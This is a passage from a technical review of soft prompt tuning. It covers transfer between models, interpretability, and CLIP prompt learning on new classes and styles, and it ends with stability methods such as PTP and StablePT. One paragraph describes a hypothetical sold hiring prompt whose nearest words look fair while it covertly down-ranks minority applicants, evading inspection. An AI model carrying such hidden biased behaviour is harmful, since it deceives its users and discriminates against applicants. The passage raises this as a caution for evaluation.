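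Trabucco and colleagues found a sharper contrast between trained vectors and real words. They fitted a linear map from one model's embeddings to another's, using more than 40,000 words that both models had. Ordinary words left out of the fitting worked almost as well after being mapped to the second model as they had in the first. Trained vectors lost much of their performance, which suggests that they rely on details of one model. The task also changed between models, for example from drawing an object to finding it, so the new task is another possible cause of the loss.

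### Changing the words around a prompt

A prompt can also fail on the model it was trained for if the surrounding text changes. The Qwen3-VL study showed this with arithmetic. The researchers trained ten vectors on a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to add or multiply a list of numbers without any written instruction. Across four versions of the task, the prompts gave exactly the right answer in 86% to 100% of new examples.

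They then put the same vectors into ordinary questions. When they asked the model to elaborate on the vectors without any numbers, it produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. All 40 vectors, from all four versions, had the same musical symbol as their nearest token, so the nearest tokens did not help explain them. When a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training, the model could often name the operation. When asked what task the vectors set for 53 and 93, it produced a question about their sum and the correct answer, 146.

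Unfamiliar wording also led to wrong answers. With the multiplication prompt inside a request to elaborate or rewrite, the model gave 53 × 93 as 4,949 or 4,989 instead of 4,929. These are single examples, and the study reports no accuracy rate for the changed wording.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of surrounding text on a larger scale. They trained separate prompts for mathematics, programming, science and following instructions, then placed all four in a row, so that most of them followed vectors that were absent from their training. The combination averaged 64.5 on four tests, compared with 50.4 for the model alone. When half the training examples had random text before the prompt, the average rose to 66.6. Both results come from a single seed, but they suggest that a prompt depends less on its surroundings if they varied in training.

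### Checking a prompt by reading it

Some newer methods interpret a prompt without looking up its nearest words. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, have the model put into words the vectors that its inner layers compute from the prompt. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* instead trains a second copy of the model on pairs of soft prompts and task descriptions. Its translations, used as written prompts on new tasks, reached about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for the earlier method. Correct task descriptions did only slightly better than the translations, so even an accurate description lacks most of what the soft prompt adds.

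A fluent translation can also be wrong. The translator described a prompt for grading film reviews as one that sorts messages into invitations, requests to retweet and information. Even a correct translation cannot show how a prompt solves its task, because the translator's training examples described only what the task was. The translator would give the same description to a prompt that relied on actors' names and one that relied on words of praise.

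Any such reading needs a control with the prompt removed. In the Qwen3-VL study, the original model scored 10.8 when given only the class names and 12.5 when given instructions condensed from the model's descriptions. The same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so most of the improvement came from asking the model to describe the pictures.

Comparing the model's outputs with and without the prompt can be more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained a prompt to make a model solve mathematics problems like a further-trained version of itself. The prompt removed 86.8% of the difference between the two versions' next-word probabilities. Its clearest effect was to make words such as "But" and "Check" more likely after an intermediate result, where the model began checking its work. A written instruction to check intermediate results removed only 2.1% of the difference.

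Comparing outputs tests a prompt only on the inputs that someone thinks to try. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt's nearest words describe a fair procedure, but it lowers the ranking of applicants from a minority group. Customers who try it on a few applications could miss this if none came from that group, and reading the nearest words would lead them to think the prompt is fair.

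## CLIP: image classification with new styles and new classes

Researchers who work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, routinely test soft prompts on new kinds of input. They usually find that a soft prompt helps when familiar classes appear in a new style and hurts when the classes are new. Khashabi and colleagues did not run such tests on their GPT-2 prompts.

### Scoring a picture against class names

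CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. Its original training, on 400 million pairs of images and captions, made the vectors of a picture and its own caption point in similar directions. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". If $x$ is the image vector and $w_1,\dots,w_K$ are the text vectors for $K$ classes, CLIP's probability for class $y$ is

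$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(x, w_y)/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(x, w_i)/\tau)}$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a fixed number that sets how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. For example, if $\tau = 0.01$ and there are only two classes, "cat" with a similarity of 0.30 and "dog" with 0.28, the probability of "cat" is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88.

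The wording of the phrase matters. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, found that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy on one dataset by more than five points. Their method, CoOp (Context Optimization), replaces the words "a photo of a" with $M$ trained vectors. The input to the text encoder $g$ for class $i$ becomes

$$t_i = [v_1, v_2, \dots, v_M, c_i], \qquad w_i = g(t_i)$$

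where $c_i$ is the embedding of the class name. In the usual version, all classes share the same vectors $v_1,\dots,v_M$. Gradient descent adjusts them through the frozen text encoder, typically using 16 labelled pictures per class. Four vectors of width 512 hold only 2,048 numbers. Across 11 datasets, CoOp with 16 vectors beat hand-written prompts by about 15 points on average when the test classes were the same as in training.

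### Familiar classes in new styles

In the standard test of new styles, researchers train a prompt on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then use it to classify pictures from four other collections whose classes all come from ImageNet. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs gathered in the same way, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because earlier classifiers got them wrong, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures.

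Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, ran this test on CoOp and its later version, CoCoOp, which adjusts the prompt to each image. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test set | Hand-written prompt | CoOp | CoCoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 66.7 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.8 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.2 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
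| ImageNet-A | 47.8 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 75.2 | 76.2 |

CoOp is more accurate than the hand-written prompt in every style, by 4.8 points on ImageNet and by an average of 2.1 points on the other four sets. However, its accuracy drops more from ImageNet to those sets (12.2 points, compared with 9.6 for the hand-written prompt). Both trained prompts also beat the hand-written one when the surroundings in the pictures changed. On DOSCO-2k, a set of seven such tests, CoOp averaged 73.3%, CoCoOp 72.7% and the hand-written prompt 67.2%.

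These gains depend on the number of vectors and on the image encoder. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues compared CoOp with the hand-written prompt on the four new sets, using four image encoders. With four vectors, CoOp did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons, but with 16 vectors it did worse in five, all of them on sketches or artworks. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overfitting in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained 16 vectors on only four pictures per class, using a ResNet-50 image encoder. Their CoOp prompts averaged 39.9% accuracy on the four sets, compared with 40.6% for the hand-written prompt.

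A single hand-written phrase is also a weak baseline. Averaging over many phrases, such as "a bad photo of the cat", raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 68.7% without further training.

CoOp is still far more accurate on new styles than a linear probe, which is an ordinary classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors without the class names. With the same image encoder as in the table, the probe averaged 46.3% on the four new sets, about 11 points below the hand-written prompt.

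### Classes absent from training

To test learned prompts on new classes, Zhou and colleagues split the classes of each of 11 datasets into two halves. They trained a prompt on 16 images from each class in one half, the base classes, and tested it on each half separately. They also tested it with all the class names as options. The table gives average accuracy over the datasets.

| Prompt | Base classes | New classes | All classes together |
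|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 69.3 | 74.2 | 65.2 |
| CoOp | 82.7 | 63.2 | 65.6 |
| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 | 69.1 |

The hand-written prompt's scores show that the new classes are easier than the base classes. CoOp's 63.2% on the new classes should therefore be compared with the hand-written prompt's 74.2%, a loss of 11 points. CoOp did worse than the hand-written prompt on the new classes of every dataset, losing only 0.3 points on ImageNet but 21 on a dataset of human actions. When all the class names were offered together, CoOp's gains on base classes and losses on new ones almost cancelled out.

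The comparison slightly favours the hand-written prompts, because people had tuned their wording using all the classes, including the new ones.

A harder version of the test takes a prompt trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and applies it to the ten other datasets, which cover subjects such as textures and satellite images. CoOp's average accuracy was 63.9% and CoCoOp's was 65.7%. Zhou and colleagues give no score for hand-written prompts on this test, but their other results imply about 65.1%, so CoCoOp's advantage over hand-written prompts is only about 0.6 percentage points.

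### Why the two results differ

Once training ends, the text vectors $w_1,\dots,w_K$ for the training classes are fixed. Sketches of these classes have the same class names as the training photographs, so CLIP compares them with the same text vectors that training improved. Only the image vectors are different. CoOp does not change the image encoder, which already places a sketch of a dog fairly close to photographs of dogs.

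A new class needs a new text vector, which the text encoder has to make by combining the trained vectors with a name that never appeared beside them in training. The prompt was trained only to distinguish the base classes, not to work with new names. Suppose the base classes are flowers that differ mainly in colour. Training might produce a prompt that makes the text vectors depend more on colour and less on petal shape. The prompt would still work on paintings of those flowers, but it would do badly on new species that are all yellow.

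Yao, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Visual-Language Prompt Tuning with Knowledge-guided Context Optimization*, found evidence that fits this account. For each of the 11 datasets, they measured how far CoOp's text vectors had moved from those of the hand-written prompt. Larger distances were associated with larger losses on new classes. The texture dataset had the greatest distance and the greatest relative loss, with accuracy on new classes falling from 59.9% to 47.5%.

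### Four remedies and their costs

Yao and colleagues also compared several remedies, using 16 pictures per class. The new-style column is the average over the four ImageNet variants, and the last column is the training time per picture.

| Method | Base classes | New classes | New styles | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 69.3 | 74.2 | 57.2 | – |
| CoOp | 82.6 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 6 ms |
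| CoCoOp | 80.5 | 71.7 | 59.9 | 160 ms |
| ProGrad | 82.5 | 70.8 | 59.1 | 22 ms |
| KgCoOp | 80.7 | 73.6 | 60.1 | 6 ms |

CoCoOp makes the prompt depend on the picture. A small trained network $h$ takes the image vector $x$ and produces one extra vector, which CoCoOp adds to every vector in the prompt:

$$v_m(x) = v_m + h(x)$$

The network stays fixed after training, unlike in methods that tune the prompt again on each test image. Zhou and colleagues reason that a prompt that describes each image is less tied to one set of classes. The extra trained parameters do not explain the gain. On ImageNet, a CoOp prompt enlarged to 60 vectors, nearly the same size as CoCoOp, scored 65.3% on new classes, compared with 70.4% for CoCoOp and 67.9% for the usual four-vector CoOp.

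CoCoOp is slower than CoOp because it needs a separate pass through the text encoder for each picture, whereas CoOp processes the class names once for a whole batch. Zhou and colleagues had to train CoCoOp on one picture at a time. It also scores about two points lower than CoOp on base classes, and it still scores lower than the hand-written prompt on the new classes of 7 of the 11 datasets.

KgCoOp keeps the trained prompt close to the hand-written one. If $w_i^{\text{hand}}$ is the text vector from the hand-written phrase for class $i$, and there are $N$ training classes, the loss becomes

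$$\text{loss}_{\text{CoOp}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert w_i - w_i^{\text{hand}}\rVert^2$$

Yao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 8. KgCoOp applies its penalty to the text encoder's output, which CLIP compares with the picture. A similar penalty in the GPT-2 experiment applied to the prompt vectors before they entered the network, and it kept them close to a text without making them function like that text.

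KgCoOp beats the hand-written prompt on the new classes of seven datasets, though its average is still 0.6 points lower. It takes no longer to train than CoOp, but its accuracy on base classes is 1.9 points lower because its penalty also limits useful changes. Adding the same penalty to CoCoOp or ProGrad raised accuracy on new classes to about 74.7%, just above the hand-written prompt, but lowered accuracy on base classes by 2.5 points for CoCoOp and 3.8 for ProGrad.

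ProGrad, from *Prompt-aligned Gradient for Prompt Tuning* (2022), filters the training steps instead. Besides the usual loss, it measures how far the trained prompt's predictions $p_i$ differ from the hand-written prompt's predictions $p_i^{\text{hand}}$:

$$-\sum_i p_i^{\text{hand}}\log\frac{p_i}{p_i^{\text{hand}}}$$

This difference is zero when the two agree. When the step that fits the labelled pictures conflicts with the step that reduces this difference, ProGrad discards the conflicting part. It keeps nearly all of CoOp's accuracy on base classes but recovers less on new ones, and its average on new styles is slightly below CoOp's. It also cannot easily learn from a picture that the hand-written prompt gets wrong, because correcting the mistake means disagreeing with that prompt.

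In *Generalizable Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2024) describes KgCoOp's constraint as too rigid for the base classes and ProGrad's as too loose to preserve general knowledge. Zhang's method maximises the information that the trained and hand-written prompts share, and also trains on blends of pictures from different classes. With a ResNet-50 encoder, it scored 77.6% on base classes and 68.4% on new ones, compared with 65.1% and 69.0% for the hand-written prompt.

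### Overfitting late in training

Ma and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the later part of training. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, CoOp's test accuracy on base classes rose for about ten passes through the training images and then fell, while its accuracy on new classes fell throughout. The training loss kept improving, so it didn't reveal the decline, and with only a few images per class, few can be set aside for a validation set.

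They saved the prompt after every training pass and found the main direction in which it moved early (passes 1 to 10) and late (passes 31 to 50). On four datasets, the two directions were almost perpendicular, with inner products between −0.01 and −0.06. This is weak evidence on its own, because the prompt contains 8,192 numbers (16 vectors of width 512), and two random directions in a space that large are nearly always close to perpendicular.

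A second experiment was more informative. Ma and colleagues repeated the training from the same starting values but allowed the prompt to move only along the main early directions. Test accuracy rose and stayed high. When they allowed only the late directions, accuracy rose and then fell, as in ordinary CoOp. Their remedy, SubPT, uses the first version. If the rows of $U$ are the main early directions and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, each step becomes

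$$v \leftarrow v - \alpha\, U^\top U\, \nabla\text{loss}(v)$$

The table shows their results with a ResNet-50 encoder and four pictures per class, so the scores are not comparable with those above, which used 16 pictures per class.

| Method | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| CoOp | 72.1 | 58.8 |
| CoCoOp | 71.9 | 60.4 |
| SubPT | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| SubPT with a penalty on new names | 73.0 | 66.9 |

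SubPT improves both scores and raised the average on new styles from 39.9% to 42.9%, above the hand-written prompt. It requires training every prompt twice and choosing where the early stage ends. Ma and colleagues used different cut-offs for different numbers of pictures, and used all of training for two datasets where they had seen no overfitting. That choice seems to rest on test accuracy, which a user would not have.

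The larger gain, in the last row, comes from a penalty that keeps the text vectors for class names outside the training set close to the vectors from hand-written prompts. Training in this test used the names of the actual new classes but none of their pictures, so the result applies when a user knows in advance which classes will be added.

### Which gains hold up

The measured gain on new classes depends heavily on which CoOp results are used as the baseline. Zhou and colleagues reported 63.2% accuracy for CoOp on new classes, but Yao and colleagues obtained 68.0% with the same kind of image encoder, number of pictures, number of vectors and starting words. KgCoOp's gain is 10.4 points over the first result and 5.6 over the second. Later papers, including *Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* (2026), still use the lower figure.

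CoCoOp's gain over CoOp on new classes is less certain. With a ResNet-50 encoder and four images per class, the gain was 6.1 points in Yao and colleagues' results but only 1.7 in Ma and colleagues' results. This may be because Yao and colleagues started four vectors from "a photo of a", whereas Ma and colleagues started 16 vectors from random values.

Many later comparisons reuse published scores. *ProCAP* (2026), for example, takes the scores of competing methods from their original papers. *ReBaPL* (2025) instead re-ran three leading methods with the same seeds and hardware, because different hardware can give inconsistent results.

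Results also vary with the random seed. *Modular Prompt Learning Improves Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that new-class results vary a lot, and reports six runs for this reason. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, the variance over three seeds averaged 1.55 for CoCoOp and 0.57 for KgCoOp, or standard deviations of about 1.2 and 0.8 points. KgCoOp's advantage over CoOp is well above these deviations, but the differences among recent methods on new styles are much smaller. In *MSGCoOp* (2025), KgCoOp averages 60.1%, MaPLe 60.3% and the paper's own method 60.4%.

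Some newer methods beat the hand-written prompt's 74.2% on new classes. *Guided Prompt Evolution for Vision-Language Models Adaptation* lists 75.1% for MaPLe, which also trains vectors for the image encoder, and 76.1% for PromptSRC. But good scores on new classes and on new styles may come from different prompts. According to *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (2025), a review of the field, researchers train for less time before new-style tests than before new-class tests, to avoid overfitting. A user has to choose one length of training without knowing which kind of change the prompt will face.

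### When the background predicts the label

Inputs can also change when familiar kinds of picture appear in new proportions. In Waterbirds, a dataset for telling land birds from water birds, about 95% of the birds of each kind appear against the matching background, land or water, so a model can do well in training by using the background. Worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background, exposes this.

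Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, measured it on three datasets of this kind. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. In MetaShift, cats appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Hand-written prompt | CoOp | Debiased prompt |
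|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.2 (84.0) | 58.4 (90.8) | 86.5 (90.2) |
| CelebA | 82.9 (85.8) | 23.9 (94.4) | 88.4 (89.7) |
| MetaShift | 90.8 (96.2) | 90.8 (96.6) | 93.8 (96.0) |

On CelebA, CoOp raised average accuracy by almost nine points but lowered accuracy on the worst group, presumably blond men, by 59 points. Twelve trained vectors were enough to pick up accidental cues here, which counts against the idea that a soft prompt is too small to do so. Jiang and colleagues describe prompt tuning as harmful on Waterbirds in their introduction, but in their results CoOp improved accuracy on the worst group there by 15 points. The hand-written prompt already did badly on that group.

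Their remedy changes how much each training picture counts. CLIP first guesses the background or gender in each picture from a written description, so nobody has to label these by hand. If group $g$ has $N_g$ pictures and the prompt gives their correct labels an average probability of $\bar p_g$, each picture gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big(\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big)$$

Rare and difficult groups therefore count for more, and $\eta$ controls how much a group's difficulty matters. The image and text encoders stay frozen, so CoOp's failure on CelebA came from the training objective rather than from a limit on what a soft prompt can do. The method's average accuracy is 0.6 to 4.7 points lower than CoOp's. It also requires someone to name the misleading feature in advance.

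### Prompts made of pixels

Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, trained pixels instead of text vectors. Their visual prompt is a border 30 pixels wide, which they add to every picture while leaving CLIP and the written class phrases unchanged. For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, the border contains

$$2 \times 3 \times 30 \times (224 + 224 - 60) = 69{,}840$$

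trained numbers. They tested it on three datasets from WILDS. In Camelyon17, a model has to detect tumours in tissue from a new hospital. The other two datasets involve satellite images from new regions and years, and wildlife photographs from new cameras.

| Method | Wildlife | Satellite | Tumours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written phrases only | 14.1 | 13.5 | 52.7 | 26.8 |
| Visual prompt | 51.7 | 32.9 | 89.8 | 58.1 |
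| Linear probe | 66.7 | 36.3 | 84.9 | 62.6 |

On tumours, the visual prompt beat the linear probe by 4.9 points and full fine-tuning by 6.5. It did worse than the probe on the other two datasets, so its average across all three was 4.5 points lower than the probe's.

Like Lester and colleagues, Bahng and colleagues attribute the prompt's robustness to the frozen weights. They point out that the visual prompt trails full fine-tuning by 3.5 points on these three datasets, compared with 8.7 points on 12 ordinary ones. The two comparisons use different tasks, so the narrower gap could reflect the choice of datasets. Freezing the weights also cannot explain why the visual prompt beat a linear probe on tumours, because a linear probe leaves CLIP's weights frozen too.

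### Damaged pictures and misspelled questions

*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 ways of adapting a model on inputs with 96 kinds of image corruption, including blur and snow, and 87 kinds of text corruption, including typing errors and missing words. The four datasets involve answering questions about pictures, judging statements about them and writing captions. The models, CLIP-BART and CLIP-T5, use CLIP's image encoder but generate text, so the results do not apply directly to CLIP's classification of pictures.

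Chen and colleagues define relative robustness as the score on damaged inputs divided by the score on clean ones. This ratio can be misleadingly high for a poor method, since a model that always gave the same answer would score 100%. This was a problem for soft prompts, which answered at most 46.8% of clean questions correctly on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, compared with 66.8% for full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues therefore left out the robustness scores of soft prompts on the question and judgement tasks.

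Captioning allows a fairer comparison, because the soft prompts came closer to the other methods on clean pictures. On damaged pictures, the two versions of soft prompting kept 67.7% and 68.6% of their clean scores, full fine-tuning kept 68.4%, and the two versions of LoRA kept 68.5% and 69.3%. The soft prompts were no more robust than methods that change the model's layers.

On VQAv2, damaged text lowered scores more than damaged pictures did. An adapter kept 85.8% of its score with damaged pictures and 77.6% with damaged questions, and single-character changes lowered scores the most. Lengthening the soft prompt improved clean scores on all four datasets but did not reliably improve relative robustness.

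## Training methods meant to make language-model prompts stable

Most of the corresponding work on language models aims for similar results from every training run, whereas the remedies for CLIP are meant to protect accuracy on new classes and styles. Researchers have tried adding noise to the inputs, training fewer parameters, choosing better starting values, moving the soft prompt out of the frozen model and controlling how much attention the prompt receives. They report tests on unfamiliar kinds of text for only one of the methods below.

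### Smoothing the loss with noisy inputs

In *PTP*, Chen, Huang and Cheng (2023) measured instability in P-Tuning v2, a form of prefix tuning, on a frozen RoBERTa-large. Over five random seeds, the variance of its scores was 1.45 on RTE, 0.74 on BoolQ and 1.16 on WiC. The variance for full fine-tuning was about a tenth as large.

To look for a cause, they plotted the loss while shifting the embedded input slightly, along the gradient and in a random direction at right angles to it. The surface had many sharp peaks, and they concluded that this steepness makes training unstable. Their method, PTP, therefore trains the prompt $P$ on disturbed inputs:

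$$\min_P\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\text{loss}(P;\,x+\delta,\,y)\big]$$

In the random version, $\delta$ is Gaussian noise on a few of the input vectors. In the adversarial version, $\delta$ is the disturbance of limited size $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most. The training program approximates it by taking several steps of size $\alpha$ up the gradient, each time pulling the result back within the limit:

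$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\,\nabla_\delta\,\text{loss}\big)$$

Chen and colleagues also altered the input text, either by replacing random tokens with a mask token or by swapping words for similar ones. For each batch, they updated the prompt once on the original inputs and once on the altered ones, using the same correct answers for both.

A simple case shows why averaging over noise smooths a surface. If the loss contains a ripple $\cos(kx)$, its average under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is

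$$e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\cos(kx)$$

A ripple with peaks $2\sigma$ apart shrinks to less than 1% of its height, while one with peaks $10\sigma$ apart keeps 82%.

The link to random seeds is less direct because the plots show the effect of changing the input, while training changes the prompt. The plots mainly show that a prompted model is sensitive to small changes in its input. Full fine-tuning is steadier, but there is no plot for it, so we can't tell whether its surface is smoother.

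The variances below come from five seeds on FewGLUE, a version of SuperGLUE with 32 training examples per task. The baseline is P-tuning.

| Training method | RTE | WSC | WiC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-tuning | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.45 |
| With random noise | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| With masked tokens | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| With substituted words | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
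| With adversarial noise | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

With five runs per method, a difference in variance on a single task could plausibly be due to chance unless one variance is nearly ten times the other. The largest ratio here is 5.4. The drop in variance across all four tasks is stronger evidence than the drop on any one task.

However, this experiment also trained the model's weights, so it does not measure the stability of a soft prompt on a frozen model. For frozen models, Chen and colleagues give only a chart, which shows lower variance for BERT-large on all eight SuperGLUE tasks. They chose models on the whole validation set and measured variance on the same set, a practice criticised in the RoBERTa audit.

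PTP also makes two updates per batch, while ordinary prompt tuning makes one. In the audit, the spread between seeds depended on the number of training steps, so the extra training could explain some of the reduction.

Adversarial noise also raised average scores. With frozen weights, it added about 2.0 points to P-Tuning v2 on BERT-large and 1.8 on RoBERTa-large. The published version of *PTP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a comparison with Span-Off, an existing data-augmentation method, which achieved about two-fifths of that gain on both models. The effect also depends on the strength of the noise. On COPA, strong adversarial noise lowered BERT-large's accuracy from 73.0% to 69.0%.

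Substituting words reduced the variance between runs on WiC by more than three-quarters, but accuracy rose only from 56.3% to 56.6%, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

### Training ten numbers instead of 76,800

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning*, reduced the spread in results by restricting which prompts training can reach. They hypothesized that good prompts for different language tasks lie in a common region, where a few numbers are enough to specify each prompt.

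They worked with BART-base, a language model with 139 million weights, and 120 tasks with 16 or 32 training examples each. They first trained an ordinary prompt $P_i$ of 100 vectors for each of 100 tasks. Then they trained one small network, $f$, to compress each prompt into a short list of numbers, and another, $g$, to expand the list into a prompt again. For each task, the loss was

$$\text{loss}\big(g(f(P_i))\big) + \alpha\,\lVert g(f(P_i)) - P_i\rVert^2$$

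The first term trains the rebuilt prompt to perform the task, and the second trains it to resemble the original. For a new task, Qin and colleagues froze $g$ and trained only a short vector $V$, using $g(V)$ as the prompt. $V$ had between 5 and 250 trained numbers, compared with 76,800 in an ordinary prompt for this model.

With 250 numbers, the method reached 97% of ordinary prompt tuning's performance with new training samples from the original 100 tasks, and 83% on the 20 tasks left out. The restricted space sometimes contained good prompts that training did not find. Compressing and rebuilding the prompts for the original 100 tasks kept nearly all of their performance, but training $V$ from scratch on the same data did worse.

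They measured stability with ten numbers, over ten runs per task. The figures are standard deviations averaged over tasks.

| Method | 100 original tasks | 20 new tasks | All 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 3.06 | 4.19 | 3.25 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.16 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| Training ten numbers | 1.12 | 0.73 | 1.06 |

The spread was small, but performance generally fell as the number of dimensions decreased. A search confined to ten dimensions can reach fewer solutions, good or bad.

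Using the result as a starting point for ordinary prompt tuning avoids much of this drawback. Qin and colleagues trained the ten numbers on each of the 20 new tasks, expanded them into a full prompt, and then tuned all 76,800 of its values. The standard deviation was 1.65, compared with 4.19 for ordinary prompt tuning, and average performance was 103.4% of the ordinary level. The final stage trained as many numbers as ordinary prompt tuning does, so the improvement must come from the better start, the extra training or both.

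A shared region learned from one kind of task does not work well for every other kind. When Qin and colleagues built it from classification tasks alone, it worked well for new classification tasks but poorly for tasks such as writing text, and the reverse was also true. All of these tests measure how well a new task is learned from its own examples, not how well a finished prompt works when its inputs change.

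### Prompts trained in advance

Two earlier methods, PPT and SPoT, also look for a better starting prompt, but they do so by first training the prompt itself on other data. PPT uses exercises built from 10 gigabytes of unlabelled text, and SPoT uses labelled language tasks. In *StablePT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-ran both on RoBERTa-base alongside their own method, using eight classification tasks with 64 training examples and ten seeds for each. The table gives averages over the tasks.

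| Method | Trained numbers | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 7,700 | 60.9% | 3.2 |
| PPT | 7,700 | 64.3% | 1.4 |
| SPoT | 7,700 | 65.9% | 1.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 135 million | 69.8% | 2.6 |
| StablePT | 13.1 million | 72.6% | 0.7 |

Training prompts in advance cut the spread by more than half and improved accuracy, without adding parameters to the final prompt. This training took 26 hours for PPT and 31 hours for SPoT on one A100 GPU. On RoBERTa-large, it took nine days for PPT and eight for SPoT. An operator only has to do this training once per model and can then use the result for many tasks.

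The benefit of pre-training a prompt depends on the training data. SPoT beat PPT by 0.7 points on film reviews but by 3.0 points on fake-news detection. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to mismatches between pre-training and the later task.

With enough training, the starting values may matter much less for the final score. In *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control* (2024), Sedov, Kadamba and Hachalli Karanam trained 20 prompt vectors on Llama 3.2 1B to answer SQuAD questions. They drew the starting values from several distributions, some far from any real word. The trained vectors often stayed in the region where they had started, but the final quality was the same whatever the starting values. Training from distant starting values took longer to reach a given loss, so those values would look worse if training stopped early.

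Initializing a prompt with the embeddings of a written instruction takes almost no extra work, but it does not suit every model. Janusko and colleagues tried it on their judge models, using a sentence that asked for a rating from 1 to 5. It worked better than random initialization on all three rating scales for both Llama models, but worse on all three for Qwen 3.5 9B. These rankings come from a single seed.

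### A soft prompt outside the frozen model

StablePT, the most accurate and stable method in the table above, keeps the soft prompt out of the frozen model (Liu and colleagues). In ordinary prompt tuning, the soft prompt enters the model along with the text, so a badly chosen vector can disturb every later layer.

The frozen RoBERTa receives only the text and a written prompt with a blank, such as "The sentiment of the review is …". Its output goes to an added, trainable transformer layer, which fills the blank with a word for the answer. A second added layer receives the soft prompt, whose ten vectors act as queries that collect information from the first added layer's output. The method then averages the results into one vector $h_i$ for each text.

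A contrastive loss then pulls the vectors of texts with the same label together and pushes the others apart. For two texts $i$ and $j$ in a batch with the same label, it contains the term

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(h_i,h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(h_i,h_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ has the same role as in CLIP's formula. The full loss adds this to the usual loss for filling the blank.

In this design, the answer comes from the first added layer, before the soft prompt appears, so the soft prompt cannot directly affect an individual prediction. It only influences how that layer learns, through the gradients of the contrastive loss. Random starting values are therefore unlikely to still cause large differences.

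Liu and colleagues tried five ways of choosing those values. On film reviews, StablePT's accuracy stayed between 82.3% and 83.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 1.50 for a method that puts written and soft prompts into the model together. Rewording the written prompt affected accuracy more. Across six versions with the same meaning, StablePT's accuracy ranged from 81.5% to 84.8%. Liu and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.11 for StablePT and 11.02 for the combined method, but these figures are variances. The correct standard deviations are 1.05 and 3.32.

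Liu and colleagues report that StablePT scores 6.97 points above the average of ten competing methods. But it scores only about 1.9 points above the best competitor, a fully fine-tuned model with soft prompts and a contrastive loss. StablePT also trains about 1,700 times as many parameters as prompt tuning, mostly in the added layers.

One of their own controls suggests that those layers and the written prompt do most of the work. On four of the tasks, they removed the soft prompt and the contrastive loss altogether:

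| Method | Average accuracy, four tasks | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 59.9% | 3.0 |
| StablePT without a soft prompt | 71.5% | 1.2 |
| Full StablePT | 73.0% | 0.6 |

StablePT without its soft prompt still achieved nearly nine-tenths of the accuracy gain and about three-quarters of the reduction in spread. The results therefore support training a small layer on top of a frozen model more than they support StablePT as a way to stabilise soft prompts.

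The same paper also tests the effect of training data. On these four tasks, prompt tuning's average standard deviation fell from 3.0 with 64 examples to 0.8 with the full training sets. Moving from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large did not reduce it, leaving it at 3.2, though both models are small by current standards. StablePT lost its lead with the full training sets, averaging 80.1% with a standard deviation of 0.6, while full fine-tuning averaged 85.4% with a standard deviation of 0.5.

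### Rewarding steady attention

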